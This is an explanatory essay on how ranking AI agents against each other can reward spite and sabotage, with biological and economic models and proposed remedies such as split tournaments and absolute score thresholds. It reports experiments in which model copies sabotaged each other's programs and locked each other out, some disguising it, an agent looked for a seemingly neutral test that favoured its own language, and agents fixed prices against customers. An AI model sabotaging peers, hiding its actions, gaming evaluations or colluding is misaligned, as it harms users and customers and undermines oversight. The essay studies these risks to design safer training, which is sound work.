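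On average, the models made harmful choices 46% of the time in the tournament, 43% when alone without pressure and 58% when alone under threat of elimination. The tests differed in several ways, but they provide little evidence that a visible ranking has as much effect as that threat. Agents in the lower half of the standings made harmful choices about as often as those in the upper half.

Agents made a harmful choice 63.3% of the time in the round after the simulation removed one of their posts, compared with 34.5% after a round without a removal. Sakib and colleagues conclude that punishment did not deter the agents. However, agents that often post harmful memes also have more posts removed, so they account for more of the rounds that follow a removal. The comparison therefore cannot show whether punishment made any particular agent more or less harmful.

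### Sabotage without a ranking

The clearest case of unprompted sabotage comes from a test with no rank reward. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes runs in which three copies of the same model worked on one piece of software for four hours. The researchers asked each copy to rewrite the software in a different programming language, without mentioning the other copies. They ran the test 120 times for each of several Claude models.

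All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began shutting down each other's programs and blocking each other's access to the system, and some disguised what they were doing. Some conflicts ended when one agent locked the others out or when all but one gave up. In others, the agents realised that they had conflicting instructions and agreed to a truce. They often apologised, repaired the damage and asked for a human to decide.

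The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. Some truces came after sabotage. In some runs with Mythos models, one agent locked out the others and later restored their access.

These agents' task resembled a winner-take-all contest, although nobody ranked them. The software could end up in only one of the three languages, so one agent could fully succeed only if the other two failed. Giving agents incompatible tasks can therefore create the same incentive as offering a single prize. Their sabotage is more surprising than the peer reviewers' because they had no instructions to compete, while the reviewers chose sabotage from a list.

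Some of the Mythos 5 agents ended the sabotage by agreeing to rank the languages by how well the software performed in each, and to accept the winner. They still competed over how to measure performance, and the agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favor Rust. When Rust won, the others accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

Agents rewarded for their own score may cooperate at an outsider's expense. In another experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost them all the same amount, with each agent trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without messages, they still matched each other's prices by watching a public list. Customers would have paid more as a result. An agent rewarded for having the highest profit would have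 had less reason to keep everyone's prices up, because equal profits would not put it ahead.

The AI-testing company Andon Labs runs a longer contest of this kind, called Vending-Bench Arena. Each agent manages a vending machine at the same location, and its score is the money it makes. According to Futurism, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices there. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms. The article gives Opus 5 the highest average balance, $11,182. This may not measure its success against rivals, because the figure could come from Andon Labs' separate solo test, which averages five runs per model according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

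Reece (2026) quotes a news account of how the agreement in the later contest broke down. All three agents bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, which reduced its profit per bottle from 65 cents to 64. If the three had been sharing sales equally and all the customers then switched to Sol's machine because it was the cheapest, Sol's profit would have nearly tripled.

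Sol's rivals would have lost those sales, but Sol gained only from the customers it could attract. If the contest had rewarded only the agent with the most money, damaging a rival's machine could have helped Sol even if the customers then went elsewhere.

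## Does selecting agents by their ranking favour spite, and can that be avoided?

A developer can play several versions of an agent against each other, keep the most successful and build the next versions from those. If the versions that harm their rivals finish higher, more of their copies will survive, even if the agents receive no reward for their place and don't know that a ranking exists.

Natural selection works in much the same way. An animal's genes spread if it leaves more surviving young than its competitors do, so it can gain by raising more young or by reducing the number its competitors raise.

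### Harm in small populations

In 1970, the biologist W. D. Hamilton suggested that animals in small populations could evolve to harm others at a cost to themselves. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, explain the condition for this. Suppose a habitat has room for a fixed number of young, so any place that one animal's young lose goes to another's. An animal gives up *c* of its own young to destroy *h* of a rival's, which frees *c* + *h* places. If all *N* animals share these places equally, the attacker comes out ahead when

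(*c* + *h*)/*N* > *c*, or *h* > (*N* − 1) × *c*

The threshold is the same under a relative-score reward. The table shows how many surviving young each animal gains or loses if the attacker gives up 1 to destroy 6.

| Animals | Attacker | Target | Each bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2.5 | −2.5 | none |
| 4 | +0.75 | −4.25 | +1.75 |
| 7 | 0 | −5 | +1 |
| 10 | −0.3 | −5.3 | +0.7 |

In a population of fewer than seven animals, the attack spreads the attacker's genes even though the attacker loses some young at first. In a larger population, too many of the freed places go to bystanders. A bystander always gains one more place than the attacker because it shares the benefit without losing any young to the attack.

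Biologists call an act spiteful only if it leaves the animal that performs it with fewer surviving young overall. This definition depends on the act's effects and does not require a wish to see others suffer. In the group of four, the attacker ends up with more surviving young, so Patel and colleagues would call the attack selfish. They argue that earlier researchers misclassified such attacks by leaving out the places that come back to the attacker. In their model, true spite evolves only if animals can direct harm at those less related to them than the bystanders are, so that their relatives benefit.

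Economists use a version of the argument that does not involve genes. In *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, Schaffer (1988) asked which strategies can survive in a finite population when a few players try something else. Schaffer found that players with such a strategy act to raise their own payoff and to lower their competitors' payoffs, and that they do more to harm competitors when the population is smaller. In effect, selection favors the player whose payoff exceeds the average of the others by the most.

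Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, apply this to a contest between two equal sides. A side's chance of winning is its share of total effort, and each member of the winning side gets the same prize. With one player on each side and a prize of 100, if both players maximise their own expected payoff, each spends 25 on effort and has an expected payoff of 50 − 25 = 25.

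Now suppose one player raises its spending from 25 to 50. It wins two-thirds of the time, and its expected payoff falls by 8.3, to 66.7 − 50 = 16.7. Its rival's expected payoff falls by twice as much, to 33.3 − 25 = 8.3. The player who spends more now expects less than before but more than its rival, so selection on relative success favors it. The process stops when both players spend 50 and neither expects a profit. A player who then cut its spending to 25 would expect a profit but would fall behind its rival.

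The table compares the effort that maximises a player's own payoff with the effort that selection favors as the two sides grow.

| Players in total | Effort that maximises own payoff | Effort that selection favors | Extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 100% |
| 4 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 33% |
| 10 | 5 | 5.6 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 1% |

With a hundred players, each behaves almost as if only its own payoff mattered. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) similarly reports that, under strong selection, spite became rarer as the population grew. The model was of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.

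But a large population does not help if each member competes with only a few others. Male fig wasps, for example, fight over the females inside a single fig, and Patel and colleagues note that the fighting is much more intense when the fig contains fewer males.

*Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* notes that the standard model of selection compares a strategy with the population average, whoever its opponent was. Under that rule, an agent in a very large pool gains nothing by giving up 1 point to destroy 3 of an opponent's. If a developer instead keeps the winner of each match and discards the loser, the same attack puts the agent 2 points further ahead of the opponent it must beat to be kept. Agents then have the same incentives as in a population of two, even if the pool contains a thousand.

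### Would selected agents want others to fail?

These models explain why harmful behavior can spread but not the motives behind it. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) treats spite as a motive that an agent may have only under some conditions. A spiteful agent would be less averse to a destructive conflict because it would value its opponent's losses. Macé and colleagues also expect a capable AI system to protect its preferences from change, so spite acquired in training might last.

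Training might produce spite in several ways. An agent could learn it by imitating vengeful people, for example, or because a reputation for spite makes others give in. Ranking matters most when spite is a direct proxy for success. If a developer keeps only the agent with the highest score, an agent can improve its chances of being kept by lowering the others' scores. An agent that simply wanted the others to fail would therefore tend to do well, and selection might preserve that desire along with the behavior.

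However, an agent that wanted only to finish first would also harm its rivals, and would choose its targets better. In the four-agent example, if B wants to win, it attacks A, because only that attack lifts B into first place. If B only wants somebody to lose points and picks a target at random, it attacks A one time in three and otherwise stays second. A developer who keeps the winner would therefore keep the B that wants to win three times as often as the spiteful B.

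Spite is a better substitute for ambition when an agent gives up little to harm others. If B could attack all three rivals without giving anything up, both kinds of B would do so and finish first. Spite also works better against a single opponent, because the agent can't choose the wrong target, although a spiteful agent might still give up too much to attack. This suggests that two-player zero-sum training could favor spite more strongly than a large free-for-all does. Macé and colleagues warn that training on many zero-sum games could favor a general desire to harm others, and they suggest replacing some of these games with tasks that teach the same skills.

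Konrad and Morath find that selection in their contest can favor players who care about their teammates, players who want to hurt the other side, or players with some of each motive. With two players on each side, a player who values a teammate's gains one-third as much as its own, and is indifferent to its opponents, makes exactly as much effort as a player who is indifferent to its teammate and values each opponent's losses one-sixth as much as its own gains. Their effort therefore doesn't show which motive they have, and selection in this contest cannot favor one over the other. But they might act very differently if they could hurt an opponent without helping a teammate.

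Macé and colleagues are also unsure how training shapes an agent's final goals. They consider two possibilities:

- **The order of training matters a great deal.** An agent picks up rough motives early on, such as harming others in certain situations, and these later settle into a lasting goal. To prevent spite, developers would have to predict both the early motives and what they turn into.
- **The order matters little.** The final goal depends on what the training rewards and on which solutions the network learns most easily. Removing rewards for harm might then reduce spite. But it would not help if training tended to produce agents that only pretended to share its aims, or if the goals they learned did not carry over to new situations.

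Macé and colleagues are not confident that developers could reduce spite in an AI system whose goals had already gone wrong. They still think it is worth trying, partly because some of the changes to training may require few resources. One possible drawback is that other agents might offer worse deals to an agent they know is not spiteful, but the researchers expect this effect to be small.

Experiments could test the direct-proxy argument. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests using simulations to study how models' characteristics hold up under different kinds of training and degrees of competition. Researchers could select some agents by rank and others by their own scores, then put both in a game where attackers lose points and cannot improve their place. If only the agents selected by rank still attacked, they would probably have kept a desire to harm after it stopped being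 useful. Researchers would still have to rule out habit and allow for attacks meant as punishment, since Macé and colleagues want agents to be able to punish uncooperative behavior to deter it.

### Ranking agents that cannot affect one another

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), like the ranking methods for training language models mentioned earlier, compares separate attempts that cannot affect one another. *Seirênes* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer receives a reward, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The method then calculates

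advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are, and the method adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. Training makes the model more likely to give answers with a positive advantage and less likely to give those with a negative one.

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7. If only one were correct, its advantage would be about 2.6. A correct answer would therefore have a larger advantage if the other one were wrong. But the model cannot exploit this, because nothing it writes in one answer can change another.

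*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) uses GRPO in games where some players hide their roles. The method compares several playthroughs by the same model from the same or a similar starting position, rather than comparing the players at one table. One playthrough cannot interfere with another, so this comparison gives the model no reason to harm anyone. The game's own reward may still give it a reason if it has to defeat the other players to win.

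The separation between attempts could also fail. If several ran on one computer and could delete each other's files, each would gain by ruining the others, and training would reinforce the deletion. Anthropic's test with three copies of a model working on one piece of software shows that copies will interfere with each other when they share a workspace and their tasks conflict. Developers who train agents with group comparisons should therefore give each attempt its own workspace.

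### Splitting the entrants into two groups

Many contests are meant to test how well agents deal with each other, so the organiser cannot keep them apart. Smaller prize gaps, hidden standings and penalties for particular acts such as collisions can weaken the incentive to harm rivals, but they do not remove it. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld proposes a design that would remove it.

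Oesterheld has in mind tournaments like those the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to exploit each other. People submit strategies, every strategy plays every other, and the organiser ranks them by total score. Suppose a player occasionally gets the chance to secretly remove 100 points from its opponent's score without affecting its own. A player interested only in its own score has no reason to do this, but one that wants to place highly should always do it, and should even give up a few points for the chance, because the opponent might otherwise finish above it.

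The proposed solution is to split the entrants at random into two groups. Each strategy plays every strategy in the other group and none in its own. The organiser then ranks each group separately by the scores its members earned. Reducing an opponent's score by 100 points may lower that opponent's place in the other ranking, but it cannot improve the attacker's own place. If the attack also lowers the attacker's own score, the attacker risks falling behind members of its own group.

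Even in a large field, two entrants still have an incentive to damage each other when they are the only ones who can realistically win and, as Oesterheld adds, can recognise each other. The split removes this incentive too, because the two favourites are either in the same group and never meet, or in different groups and don't compete for the same place.

Oesterheld compares the idea to a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders have no reason to understate what they would pay, because the winner's bid does not set the price. Peer review offers a closer parallel, since a conference can avoid giving reviewers papers that compete with their own. This would have removed the reason for sabotage in the simulated conferences described earlier, at least for reviewers who cared only about their own papers.

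#### What the split costs

Splitting the field means the organiser learns less about each strategy. With 40 entrants, a strategy normally meets 39 opponents, but after an even split it meets only 20. If luck in the choice of opponents is the main source of error, the error in a strategy's average score grows by about 40%. The lost information matters less in a large tournament, where half the field is still a good sample, but the incentive to harm a randomly chosen opponent is also weaker there. The split is therefore most useful in small tournaments, where it also loses the most information.

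Rankings can also encourage risky strategies if only the top few places earn a prize, and the split doesn't fix this. Oesterheld gives the example of a strategy that scores 100 and wins 10% of the time, but otherwise scores nothing and comes last. Its average score is only 10, yet an entrant might prefer it to one that reliably scores 90 and finishes between tenth and twentieth. The incentive is just as strong in a ranking of 20 strategies as in a ranking of 40.

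Games with more than two players would need more than two groups. A four-player game would need four, with one player from each group in every match. With only two groups, at least two players in a match would come from the same group and could gain by harming each other. If there were 40 entrants, each of the four groups would have ten members.

Splitting the entrants also cannot remove incentives that come from the game itself. In a battle royale, a player's score depends on outlasting the other players in the match, so it benefits when they are eliminated, even if it never competes with them in the overall ranking. The split works best when a player can earn a good score without anyone else doing badly.

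#### How outside observers could undo it

The incentive to harm opponents can return if outsiders make their own ranking. If the organiser publishes all the strategies, anyone can run an ordinary tournament with them and announce a different winner. Entrants who expect that ranking to bring prestige will again want their opponents to do badly. Oesterheld thinks organisers might have to make the tournament hard to reproduce, but he also thinks that in many cases nobody would bother to publicise an alternative ranking.

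Publishing only the scores could cause the same problem, because observers might call the highest scorer across both groups the real winner. This comparison is unfair in a small tournament because the two groups faced different opponents. It becomes more reasonable, and therefore more tempting, as the number of entrants grows.

The organiser could instead publish only how far each strategy finished behind its group's winner, but observers could still compare the two winners if both groups contained nearly identical strategies, such as one that never cooperates. If that strategy finished 90 points behind the winner in Group A and 105 behind in Group B, an observer could infer that Group B's winner did about 15 points better. Publishing the rankings without scores would prevent this, but readers would no longer know whether the second-best strategy was nearly as good as the best. Entrants would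 also have more reason to take risks, because a close second would earn less recognition.

Oesterheld suspects that spiteful incentives have been fairly unimportant in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, where players have few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much themselves. More complex games may offer many. The design removes the spiteful incentive for every kind of harm, whereas penalties only work against acts the organiser has anticipated.

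### Selection by absolute score

As a more direct remedy, Macé and colleagues recommend selecting agents by their absolute performance instead of their performance relative to others. Suppose a developer keeps every agent that scores at least 8.5 points. In the four-agent example, A and B would survive with 10 and 9 points. If B attacked A, their scores would fall to 8 and 7, and the developer would discard them both.

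The standard must not depend on how the agents in the pool perform. A developer who keeps the ten highest scorers is still ranking agents, even if each score measures only what an agent achieved for itself. The same problem arises if the developer raises or lowers the standard to match the pool's average, because an agent can then lower the standard by harming others. A fixed standard avoids this but may let through too many agents or too few.

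Awarding prize money in tournaments raises a similar difficulty. Oesterheld considers it most principled to pay entrants in proportion to their scores, so that 100 points earn $100. But this would pay people merely for entering, and charging an entry fee to offset this might bring the tournament under gambling laws. The organiser also cannot stop people from giving more attention to the winner.

Scores may not be comparable across scenarios either. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 25 teams submitted language-model agents for situations such as haggling over fruit or organising a strike. The settings varied at random, and a given score could be easy to reach in one scenario and hard in another, so the organisers ranked the agents mainly by Elo ratings.

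They also rescaled each score so that 0 was the lowest possible in that scenario and 1 the highest. The average agent scored 0.426. This rescaling makes absolute selection more practical, but only if the designer can work out the best and worst possible results. It also doesn't fully correct for difficulty, since the highest possible score may be much harder to reach in some scenarios than in others.

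The contest's first stage ranked entrants but avoided most of the incentive to harm rivals, because entrants played with characters that the organisers had written and so could not lower each other's scores. Only the leading entrants went on to play each other. Organisers who write the other players do not need to split the entrants, but their characters may be less varied than real competitors. Several participants said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios than in the final ones. Smith and colleagues think the agents may have adapted too closely to the practice scenarios.

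Even without a tournament, users may compare agents and switch to the more successful ones. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who run AI assistants and tend to copy users whose assistants earned more. The simulation measures an assistant's success by its total reward over four games, each played in groups of four, scaled between the lowest and highest totals it could have earned. Harming another assistant does not raise this score. It could still make the victim's strategy less attractive to copy, but an assistant meets at most 12 of the other 511, so it can do little to improve its standing this way.

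The number of games also affects what selection favors. After a few games, an agent may look successful because it had good partners by chance, so strategies that do well in cooperative groups can spread. Over many games this luck averages out, and selection favors whatever scores highest against arbitrary opponents. Selecting by absolute score therefore does not guarantee cooperation. If an agent can score more by taking from its partners, selection will favor taking, just as a score reward would.

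### Outside competitors as a yardstick

An employer who cannot set a fixed standard can compare employees with outside candidates, whom the employees cannot sabotage. Chen (2005), in *External Recruitment as an Incentive Device*, argues that hiring from outside can improve employees' incentives when they would otherwise compete by undermining colleagues, although many people believe that it discourages existing employees by reducing their chances of promotion.

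Suppose ten equal employees compete for one promotion, with uniformly distributed luck, and one of them can harm all nine colleagues at once by hiding information they need. If there are no outside candidates, this sabotage improves that employee's chance of promotion as much as the same amount of effort would.

If ten equally good outside candidates also apply, the employee has 19 rivals and can harm only nine of them. The same sabotage is now worth 9/19 (47%) as much as the effort, and the value of harming a single colleague falls from 1/9 to 1/19 of the value of the effort. Outside candidates therefore weaken the incentive to sabotage without removing it, whereas a split into two groups removes it.

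Chen also finds that outside candidates can prevent employees from agreeing to work less. In a closed contest, one of the employees gets the promotion however little they all do, so they might all gain from such an agreement. If an outside candidate could win, the agreement would put the promotion at risk. A split tournament lacks this safeguard, since each group has a winner even if all its members do badly.

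A developer could apply the same idea to agents by ranking them alongside earlier versions or other companies' agents that had played the same game separately. These outside agents would have to be about as strong as the agents being selected. If they were much weaker, the agents being selected would still compete only with each other for first place, and would gain nearly as much as before from harming one another. If the outside agents were much stronger, none of the agents being selected could come first, and the ranking would do little to help the developer choose among them.
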